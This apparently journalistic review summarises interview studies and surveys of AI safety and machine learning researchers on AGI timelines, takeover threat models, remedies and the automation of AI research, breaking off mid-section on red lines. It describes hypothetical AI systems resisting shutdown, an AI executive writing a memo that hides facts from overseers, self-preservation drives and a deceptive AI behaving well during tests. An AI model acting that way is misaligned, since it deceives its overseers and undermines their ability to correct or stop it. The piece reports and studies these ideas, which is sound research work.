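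Other respondents described catastrophes with no sudden seizure of power. Nora Belrose, of the open-source research group EleutherAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and thought a military AI would be the most likely to carry one out. She put the chance of extreme inequality becoming permanent at around 5 per cent. Most people can now earn something by working, which limits how poor they can become, and she feared this limit would disappear if AI did every job better than people.

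Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto, worried that people might stop trusting banks and courts if those institutions come to rely on AI systems that can't follow social and legal rules. The economy could then collapse in something like a bank run. Filan imagined an economy that AI systems run almost without human help, in a way that roughly suits people until it no longer makes sense for humans to be in charge. At that point, he said, "we get Australia" as a kind of wildlife reserve.

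Four respondents doubted that any simple story could describe what will happen, and McLean often had to push people to say anything concrete. Elmore didn't think she needed a story; she would assume that AI could cause disaster until somebody showed her why it couldn't. She and Turner disagreed about the burden of proof. Turner regarded the technical case for a pause as baseless, whereas Elmore didn't think the case for caution depended on any particular threat model.

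Many respondents had little confidence in their estimates of the probability of disaster, and many complained that the question was unhelpful. So Belrose's two figures probably show mainly which danger worried her more.

### Why did so many people dissent?

McLean found more opposition to the traditional views than he had expected. This may have surprised him partly because people had not written down many of their opinions, which was why he did the study. A reader who knew the field through its best-known books would come across the takeover story far more often than the doubts about it.

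Jamie Bernardi, who ran a large introductory course on AI safety, said the field had once pictured AGI as an agent that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles. The leading systems instead got their abilities from enormous amounts of training data. If such a system sought power, Bernardi thought, it might have learned this from people rather than worked out that power is useful. Researchers would reach much the same conclusion but look for the danger in a different place.

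Recruitment probably also affected the results. McLean deliberately sought a range of opinion, and MIRI's absence removed some of the people most likely to defend the older arguments. One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* objected that most of the sample came from the AGI companies, Open Philanthropy and groups close to them, whose members the reader considered more optimistic than people at MIRI. It is therefore unsurprising that two of the 17 people rejected the older arguments outright. The variety of the alternatives is more informative, since Belrose, Hadfield and Filan each described a different process rather than a milder version of takeover.

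McLean's own opinion changed too. He came away less concerned about the classic takeover story and more concerned about inequality and institutional collapse.

### What would prevent it?

Respondents agreed more about remedies. Eight considered technical solutions important. Five of these emphasised thorough safety tests for frontier models, and four emphasised scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Seven wanted regulation, most commonly a requirement that developers test new models before release, though two others were unenthusiastic about any regulation. Six wanted the community to spread a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. Testing comes up in all three proposals, and people can support it whether they fear takeover or misuse.

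Respondents disagreed more about slowing AI down. Three were in favour, including Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI, who was not optimistic that anyone would find a good alignment strategy quickly and wanted time to try several. He conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and let reckless ones take the lead. Belrose wanted to accelerate open-source AI because she feared concentrated power and wanted ordinary people to have their own systems. Another respondent regarded the misuse of open-source models as the main existential threat.

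Six people said work on mechanistic interpretability would reduce the risk most, and two spoke against it. Four chose black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four chose work that would help governments. Hubinger argued that only interpretability could completely rule out deception. Cotra replied, in effect, that evaluations could provide up to 85 per cent of what is needed and that there may not be time to wait for breakthroughs in interpretability.

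McLean often asked whether such research could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Respondents commonly objected that almost any useful safety research could. Cotra compared AI developers to drivers in fog, with spikes and a cliff ahead and piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster towards the gold, but she would still clear it, because otherwise they will probably hit the spikes or go over the cliff. McLean had been unsure about research that simply improves people's understanding of AI, and the interviews persuaded him that on average it is good.

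*What should AI safety be trying to achieve* reports a flaw that Ngo found in McLean's question about preventing catastrophe. The question assumes that the community succeeded, so a reckless plan can be a correct answer. For example, destroying every AI chip in the world might work once in a thousand attempts and backfire in nearly all the others, but it would still be a correct answer for the one case where it worked. McLean agreed and would have changed the question, but Ngo was his second-to-last interviewee. The flaw seems to have had little effect on the answers, because most people named ordinary measures such as testing and regulation.

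### What has the community got wrong?

Respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* had many complaints about their own field. One reader thought these complaints came from two camps, each criticizing the other. On this reading, one camp wants AI safety to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and not to campaign for a pause. The other wants it to be more independent, less connected to the AGI companies and more interested in policy. The table sorts the main complaints by camp.

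| Complaint | Respondents | What that camp wants |
|---|---|---|
| Relies too much on abstract arguments | 9 | A more conventional field |
| Too insular | 8 | A more conventional field |
| Some voices push extreme or weird views | 4 | A more conventional field |
| Advocating a pause is a mistake | 3 | A more conventional field |
| Helped bring OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into existence | 5 | A more independent field |
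| Too little independent thought | 4 | A more independent field |
| Too close to those companies | 3 | A more independent field |
| Underrated public outreach and policy | 3 | A more independent field |

The two sides contradicted each other on a few points. Three people opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. Four worried about extreme messages, while Krueger thought people in the field were too scared to say plainly that AI might take over.

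But McLean names many of the critics, and several belong to both camps. Gleave disliked long abstract arguments and also wanted more voices independent of corporate interests. Turner attacked the theory, opposed a pause, and complained of "hero worship" towards the field's leaders. Bernardi thought the old picture of AGI had failed and that the movement had been wrong to neglect policy. The reader acknowledged that the two sets of complaints aren't strictly opposed and was right about the pause, but was too quick to divide the critics into two camps.

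Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work against the most common complaint. He argued that it had been reasonable when no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on, though by 2024 he considered empirical work the best option. A reader of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, the post that reports these criticisms, replied that some experiments could have started years earlier. For example, researchers at FAR.AI had found ways to attack Go-playing programs, and a suitable program had been available since about 2017.

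Another respondent in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* thought that some groups try so hard to sound normal that they mislead outsiders about the risks. For instance, they might warn policymakers about AI-designed bioweapons even if they consider another danger more likely. The respondent named no groups. If this habit is common, researchers' public warnings are a poor guide to their threat models, and long interviews with colleagues in their field may be a better one.

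### Interviews before and after McLean's

Doubts about the traditional arguments predate 2024. In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed several thinkers about reasons to expect advanced AI to be safe without special effort (*Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default*, 2020). *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) names five of them: Christiano, Gleave, Rohin Shah, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson.

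*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, estimated a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and its developers to correct problems as they appeared. He also thought that more powerful systems would become easier to interpret, because they would use concepts that people also tend to use.

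The researchers in four of these conversations agreed on three points, according to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of Shah's newsletter. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in capability unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier once people had more evidence about powerful systems, and they expected mainstream machine learning researchers to try to fix it when that evidence came.

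McLean's respondents were more worried about both the speed of progress and the developers. Four thought a hard takeoff likely, and four emphasised recklessness or carelessness at AI companies in their accounts of how extinction could happen. AI Impacts had chosen people for their optimism, so the difference doesn't show that the field became more pessimistic between 2019 and 2024. Gleave's interviews come closest to a repeated measurement, because he took part in both studies. He was among the optimists in 2019, and in 2023 he told McLean that the safety community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. But he could hold that view of the community's record without having changed his mind about the technology.

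The earlier interviews may also help explain McLean's surprise. All of Bergal's interviewees volunteered that there was too little engagement with the arguments about AI safety. Gleave and Shah both said they understood other people's viewpoints much less well than they would like, and many of the optimists said they understood MIRI's views poorly. If well-connected researchers knew so little about each other's reasons in 2019, McLean could easily have underestimated their disagreements a few years later.

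More recent interviews have covered narrower subjects. Transformer's article is about the insularity that eight of McLean's respondents complained about, and Gleave and Krueger were again among its sources. Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews were about the point at which AI systems can do AI research, a threshold that Cotra, Hubinger and Krueger had stressed.

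## How do machine learning researchers outside the safety community see AGI?

Unlike McLean's respondents, most machine learning researchers don't work on AI safety, and in early 2022 many had given AGI little thought. In February and March of that year, eight or nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates asked 97 AI researchers whether they expected AGI and what they thought of the main arguments for AI risk. Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, also hoped to interest more researchers in alignment, and the AI Safety Field-Building Hub supported the analysis.

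### How the interviews worked

Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML machine learning conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. The other five were recommended and had thought an unusual amount about alignment. The median age was about 30, 38 interviewees were doctoral students, and 57 worked in the United States. Only three said they already did alignment research. Because researchers could decline to be interviewed, people curious about the future of AI may be overrepresented.

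The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), one of the published transcripts, Gates announces four sets of questions and begins with easy ones about Duvenaud's work. The main part went roughly like this:

1. Gates asked about the biggest benefits and risks of AI, and what the world would look like in at least 50 years.
2. Gates described ten years of progress, from the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 to the language model GPT-3, and asked the researcher to imagine systems that could replace all current human jobs. Would they ever exist, and if so, when?
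3. Gates introduced an AI chief executive with orders to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to express such wishes in mathematics. What did the researcher think of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous?
4. The AI chief executive now notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs human approval for them, so it writes a memo that leaves out awkward facts. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous.

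Gates personally presented the arguments and then asked for reactions (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). If a researcher called an argument valid, this shows that she could accept it once a friendly interviewer had explained it, but not that she already believed it or would ever have raised it herself. Some researchers may also have agreed out of politeness. Gates thought that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects openness to discussion, separately from how persuasive the arguments are.

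The question about risks came before any of this, so the answers give a better idea of what was already on people's minds. In a June talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) reported answers about fairness, privacy, surveillance, manipulation, military uses, and misuse by companies and nations. One interviewee expected society to be much the same in 50 years, and thought that if it did collapse, climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war would be a much more likely cause than AI.

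One assistant did most of the qualitative coding. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check all the labels. A person who said different things at different points in the conversation could also get contradictory labels. This affects nearly all the results.

### When did they expect AGI?

According to *Interviews*, 75 per cent of the 97 interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI. Of these 73 people, 32 per cent gave a date within 50 years, 40 per cent said 50 to 200 years, 18 per cent said more than 200, and 28 per cent gave a very wide range. Some people gave several answers, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Only 23 of all 97 interviewees named a date within 50 years at any point.

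About 22 per cent thought AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Another nine people said both that it would never happen and that it would happen within some period. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the data, checked four of these nine and found that they gave the date later in the conversation. These people may have changed their minds, or they may have taken the question more seriously as they talked. The question may have encouraged this, because in asking it Gates mentioned growing investment, new talent, and better algorithms and hardware as reasons why progress might continue.

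All these answers date from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Some interviewees didn't know how capable AI systems already were, and Gates had to use GPT-3 as the example of a surprisingly capable one. Many of the interviewees would probably answer differently today.

### How did they react to the arguments for risk?

Researchers disagreed about both arguments, and many had mixed views themselves. The table shows how many people ever called each argument valid and how many ever called it invalid.

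| Argument | People who responded | Ever said valid | Ever said invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not do exactly what its designers intended | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| AI will have an incentive to avoid shutdown | 91 | 55 | 51 |

At least 18 people must have called the first argument both "valid" and "invalid", and at least 15 must have done the same for the second. Gates and Shermohammed counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives a majority in favour of each. Counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it would have given majorities against both, so it is safer to say that the researchers were split.

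Those who rejected the first argument often thought that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or would catch failures in testing before release. Others pointed out that humans are not perfectly aligned with each other, or said that perfect alignment isn't necessary. People mostly objected to the second argument by saying that developers would not give a system an objective that made it resist shutdown, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise the system. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse of AI than about misalignment.

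The interviews also changed some interviewees' opinions. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15 per cent had told Gates during the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Gates suspects that people interpreted the question about their interest as being about whether a suitable project would fit their existing research.

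### Field's survey and its two clusters

A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), covers some of the same ground with answers collected after ChatGPT's release. Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about eight were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Because only 10 per cent responded, people already interested in AI safety could easily be overrepresented.

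Field defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", perhaps with other advanced abilities. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, which Field had drawn from the objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. The survey is therefore not fully independent of Gates's work, because any objection missing from those interviews would also be missing from the statements.

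Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and they tended to want AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

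These are clusters of statements, and many individuals don't fit neatly into either. Of all respondents, 78 per cent agreed with a statement from the agent cluster, that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent agreed with one from the tool cluster, that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a researcher can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and still want her colleagues to take it seriously. For the same reason, the 78 per cent figure doesn't show that most respondents expected a catastrophe.

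Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the reasoning behind the takeover story in McLean's interviews. Gates's talk illustrates it with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch any if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently clever one has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. A robot with a different goal, such as watering plants, would have the same reason.

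According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this figure covers those who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard the term or had only heard it, and the rest knew a little about it. Yet 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Many evidently accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name, so asking whether they know the term may overstate how unfamiliar they are with the argument.

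### Are the sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments, or unconvinced by them?

There are two obvious explanations for why safety researchers worry more than their colleagues. Most machine learning researchers may not know the arguments and would worry more if they did, or they may know the arguments well enough and think they're wrong. Better teaching would help with unfamiliarity but would do little to persuade someone who has already considered the arguments and rejected them.

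Gates's results give the first explanation some support. Only 41 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and those who had were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. The stronger evidence is that 30 of the 55 people who called the first argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. If they had not been worried before, it may well have been because they did not know about the problem.

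But about as many people who were new to the term never called the argument valid after hearing it, so they can't have disagreed merely because they didn't know it. Their rejection wasn't necessarily well informed, though, since some had known the argument for only a few minutes. For example, someone who replies that companies will test their systems may not have heard the worry that a deceptive AI could behave well during the tests. Gates thought the conference authors' objections were generally less carefully considered than those of the five people recruited by recommendation.

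Some of the disagreement was also about whether AGI would ever happen. Researchers who thought it never would were less likely to accept either argument, and Gates concludes that expecting AGI is roughly a prerequisite for concern about AI risk. Someone can understand instrumental convergence perfectly well and still not be very worried by it if they think, rightly or wrongly, that a machine clever enough for it to matter is impossible.

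Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. Those who accepted the arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often that work is cited. This is weak evidence against the idea that the sceptics were more accomplished. However, academic success doesn't show that someone has studied AI risk, and the analysis tested so many correlations that some would look strong by chance.

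Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from fundamental disagreement. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The few safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than anyone else, may have produced part of the pattern. Repeating the calculation for the academics alone would be useful.

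Worry about AI could also lead people to read about alignment, rather than the other way around, and those who find the arguments convincing are more likely to become safety researchers. Safety researchers would then be better informed and more worried than their colleagues, even if the reading had persuaded hardly anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree.

Field's experiment directly tested whether reading about risk changes people's views. Respondents read a short passage, which the survey software assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about the risks of advanced technology. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of the passages. This result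 counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation but doesn't refute it. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got far enough to rate the statements again. With about 22 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Both kinds of sceptic appear in the written comments. One respondent thought the main misconception about AI risk was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Safety researchers mostly don't claim this, and the coffee robot doesn't need to be conscious. Another respondent understood the argument and disputed the reading's premise that a trend in computing power will continue until it produces human-level intelligence, comparing it with older predictions based on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

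Unfamiliarity is therefore part of the explanation, but neither study shows that it is the larger part. Alex Turner and Nora Belrose knew the takeover story well when they criticised it in McLean's interviews, but nobody knows how common such informed rejection is among ordinary machine learning researchers. An interviewer could find out by asking people to state the argument in a form its supporters would accept, then counting how many of those who succeed still reject it. An adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which concerned and sceptical participants examined their disagreement together, came closer to this than Gates's interviews or Field's survey.

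### Does AGI concern people in other places and professions?

Gates and Field both asked about AGI, so their respondents could hardly avoid discussing it. In a 2025 study, three communication researchers in Amsterdam, Bremen and Zurich asked about AI more generally in 40 interviews in the United States, China and Germany. Their interviewees worked in industry, government, universities, the media and civil society, though in China the team could not interview anyone from the last two groups. The researchers asked what people understood by AI, what it did for their organisations, and what they expected from its future. They identified three dominant sociotechnical imaginaries in each country.

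None of the nine is about AGI, which comes up in the published analysis only as one of several fashionable terms in the American industry's account of AI as the key technology of the future. Interviewees in Germany mainly discussed regulation, Europe's place in the world economy, and cooperation between companies and universities. Those in China saw AI as a way to solve social problems such as crime and an ageing population, but worried about chip supply and investors who want quick profits. People in all three countries described an international race and a fear of falling behind.

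This suggests that AGI is a much smaller part of the discussion elsewhere than in the AI safety community, but it's weak evidence about individual beliefs. A summary of dominant views can leave out things that several people mentioned, and an official who regulates hiring software may have private opinions about AGI that never come up. The study also doesn't isolate the Bay Area, since its American interviewees discussed Silicon Valley at length. In Gates's data, researchers working in Asia were less likely to expect AGI, which is weak evidence of a regional difference because there were few of them and the correlation, like many others, could be due to chance.

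In the three-country study, academics and other critics of AI hype in Germany and the United States often called AI a tool, as Field's first cluster does. One American interviewee compared it to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. But people in that study mostly used the word to insist that humans must stay responsible for what AI does, whereas Field's respondents were predicting that future systems will have no goals of their own. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control might reject that prediction and still agree with the German interviewee who said that "a human has to be in charge".

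## What do researchers at frontier labs expect when AI automates AI research?

Severin Field followed his survey with narrower interviews about what will happen once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Field and colleagues spoke to 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs, and four had left such jobs. Nine were academics, most of them doctoral students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. David Krueger, who supervised the study, had already told McLean that he found a very fast takeoff plausible.

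### Who took part, and what did they discuss?

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they found in three ways. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and wrote to people who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had defended or criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion. Seven participants came from these searches, and eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as AI that writes code and models that improve themselves. The remaining ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which the interviewers asked for names of people who might disagree. All three methods favour researchers who had already thought about the subject, so even the sceptics in the sample probably know more about it than most of their colleagues.

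The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops still more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s.

An intelligence explosion requires the intervals between AI generations to shrink. Suppose an AI system needs 12 months to design its successor, and every later generation needs half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24 however many generations there are. If every generation needed 12 months, AI would still improve, but there would be no explosion. Real systems would reach physical limits long before completing this infinite series, so what matters in practice is how long the intervals would keep shrinking. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect diminishing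 returns, which would make each improvement harder than the last.

Much of the disagreement is about what "recursive" means. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) notes that language models already revise their own outputs and train on data they generated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for a much more demanding case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and is not inevitable.

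For their interviews, Field and colleagues loosened Daniel Eth's definition of AI research automation, which requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They required only that AI contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models, because they didn't want to lead participants towards one scenario. Someone who imagined a very good programming assistant and someone who imagined a lab with no human staff could therefore both say they expected automation.

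### What path did they expect?

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path.

1. AI speeds up research, mainly by writing code, while people still check its work.
2. AI carries out parts of a project by itself, and people decide what the project is for.
3. AI runs complete research cycles, from the idea to the analysis of the results.

One lab scientist expected the first stage to bring a tool that made programming five times faster. Field and colleagues illustrate the second stage with the same scientist's hope for a code editor that would work at "three to five times my speed". The two speed-ups are about the same, so the stages must differ in how much people delegate. A professor from China said that in the third stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process.

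In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) gives a more exact criterion for the third stage, which is that results improve when people stop overseeing the work. A lab could test this by running the same projects with and without human supervision.

Participants started with programming because they thought most of the other skills would follow. One lab scientist said that a model that is really good at programming is already almost very good at machine learning research. Field adds that developers can easily train AI on programming tasks because they can check automatically whether a program runs. Nobody can check a new scientific hypothesis that way, which is why many participants thought the later stages would be harder.

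Participants' predictions diverged on what would happen after full automation. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as though it were the natural consequence, but they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would be. One lab scientist compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which an observer can see nothing. Another objected to this all-or-nothing picture and expected gradual change, much like the effect of adding more researchers.

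Only one or two participants thought recursive improvement was impossible; Field and colleagues give different numbers in different passages. By Field's later count, 12 of the 21 people who answered clearly expected current scaling trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers. Scaling means improving models mainly by using more data and computing power.

### Could a shortage of computing power slow it down?

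Computing power was the constraint participants named most often, coming up in 11 interviews. To test an idea for a better model, a researcher usually has to train one. If experiments take half of a project's time, even a researcher who thinks instantly can only double its speed, unless she also finds a way to run fewer or smaller experiments.

An earlier interview study, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), focused on this problem. In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human. The company would then have 900 times as much intellectual labour, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

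The table gives each researcher's estimates and the speed-ups that follow from them.

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | About 4 months | 10 times |
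| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

No researcher's estimate came anywhere near 900. The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow, as in an intelligence explosion, whereas researcher 4 expected a very fast start and then a slowdown. These were quick guesses, and researcher 4 stressed how uncertain they were. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson found the interviewees through their own professional networks and warn that the sample best represents people who expect fairly rapid progress. If so, the wider field may expect smaller speed-ups.

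The interviewees suggested that AI researchers could get more out of limited computing power by removing subtle mistakes before an experiment starts, stopping failing experiments early, and testing ideas on small models. But tests on small models can miss methods that work only at large scale. One interviewee thought that training a model on human feedback, which worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another was glad to hear that limited computing power might slow progress, because the idea of an explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying".

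The scenario may also exaggerate the shortage. Several interviewees pointed out that a company with so much intellectual labour would use some of it to earn money, design better chips and buy more of them.

### Can AI judge which ideas are good?

Fifteen of the participants interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was validating ideas. A language model can easily produce thousands of ideas, but somebody has to pick out the few that deserve an expensive experiment. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and a model trained on typical work tends to learn what is typical.

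Others thought research was less mysterious. One professor described it as an enormous search through the decisions that affect a model's performance and saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a doctoral student. Both views could be right about different parts of research, because a search can improve an existing design without producing a completely different one.

Five participants mentioned data instead. One lab scientist saw no definite limit on self-improvement except possibly data.

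*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen 2024), an earlier study funded by the UK AI Safety Institute, found the same division between ideas and execution. It draws on interviews with eight researchers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industry labs. All eight expected automation over the following five years to happen mainly in engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code. Two thought AI systems would run experiments from a plain description, two expected only modest help, and four were in between.

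Owen's interviewees also said that choosing a hypothesis was vital but fairly quick, while programming and debugging took much longer. AI could therefore save researchers half of their working hours and speed up research, but people would remain a bottleneck because they would still make the decisions a project's success depends on.

Comments from two interviewees suggest that ideas and execution are hard to separate. One asked whether, when an AI system tests a new design and reports failure, the researcher should conclude that the design is bad or that the AI made a mistake. Another, quoted in Owen's full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), said that writing the code yourself is part of doing good research because it shows you every decision the experiment depends on. A researcher who delegates the programming may therefore become worse at judging the results.

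### What would change their minds?

Field and colleagues asked which events would show that automation was close, and 22 of the transcripts contain answers. Eight of these mention programming. For example, the professor from China would be impressed by a model that could write 10,000 correct lines of code, because it could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks.

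Several participants cited METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete by itself, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. One lab scientist assumed that this length doubles every four months and thought five more doublings might bring it to 40 hours, about a working week. At that rate, AI would reach 40 hours after 20 months, in the spring of 2027.

Five people wanted a demonstration, such as a single AI system that trains a moderately sized model almost unaided, even if it often fails. The doctoral student who stressed how rare good ideas are wanted to see AI propose a new training method and show that it works on a large model. The student didn't think current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to make training significantly more efficient within one or two years.

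Other proposals were more unusual:

- A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on.
- A start-up founder would look for more even abilities, because a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at other things may get stuck when it tries to improve itself.
- A lab scientist would watch for the loss of human understanding. In the most extreme case, a model would try its best to explain how it achieved something and people would still be unable to follow.

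Field reports that AI systems have since passed some of the milestones. But most of the milestones measure how capable AI is, and an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. A model could rewrite PyTorch without causing this acceleration. Detecting it would require comparing successive generations of models and measuring how much research each contributed to the next. The labs have the best data for this. One non-profit researcher proposed directly measuring how much AI speeds up research at frontier companies, which would require their cooperation.

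### Would labs release such models?

Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced programming or research abilities for internal use. The results section gives a different figure. Only 20 participants had a clear position, of whom ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more nuanced answer.

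The paper doesn't reconcile the figures. Adding the six nuanced answers to the ten gives 16, one short of 17. The abstract's wording also covers governments and gradual change, so it may include people whose overall position was mixed or unclear. Field's later essay uses the figures of 50 and 20 per cent and doesn't repeat the 17. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure, because the paper shows how the answers were divided. Only five of the seven current lab employees are among those 20, so the study has little evidence from the people who know the labs' plans best.

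The participants' reasons are more informative than the totals. The table shows how many transcripts contain each one.

| Reason | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors could use the model to catch up | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is more valuable for research than for serving customers | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| The company needs revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
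| Governments might intervene | Release | 7 |
| The company's culture or business model favours openness | Release | 6 |
| Customers in other fields can find uses that the lab would miss | Release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Release | 3 |

A former lab researcher argued for internal use on the grounds that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost a company $1 million in salaries, so renting that power to the public would be a waste. The start-up founder replied, in effect, that labs can't support themselves through research alone, because they have to raise perhaps $20 billion every year and investors want to see growing revenue.

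A doctoral student expected companies to keep their largest models for internal use and train cheaper ones from them for sale, a process called distillation. Customers would then have a good product but would not know how much better the internal model was.

### Why did they consider automation dangerous?

Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their main reason was that it would make other dangers worse, a concern Field and colleagues found in 18 transcripts. Seventeen transcripts included the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six participants worried about a single company or country gaining a permanent lead, and there were another six mentions of people losing their jobs or becoming irrelevant. These counts don't support the abstract's claim that the concentration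 of power was among the most frequent concerns.

Researchers can share this view while fearing different outcomes. One may fear engineered viruses and another a takeover by misaligned AI, and both can rank automation highly because it would bring the outcome they fear sooner. They may still disagree about everything else, including which safety research is useful.

Researchers can worry about automating AI research without believing in an intelligence explosion. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 participants must have both expressed such doubts and ranked automation among the most severe risks. Even if automation only doubled the speed of research, governments would have half as much time to respond.

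The order of the questions may have raised the level of concern. Before asking about risk, the interviewers asked participants about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within one year, and then about the intelligence explosion. People who had just spent half an hour imagining very rapid progress might rank it higher as a risk than they would have at the start.

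### Red lines or transparency?

Field and his co-authors defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. They gave some participants an example from a statement by an international meeting of AI experts in Beijing, that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems.

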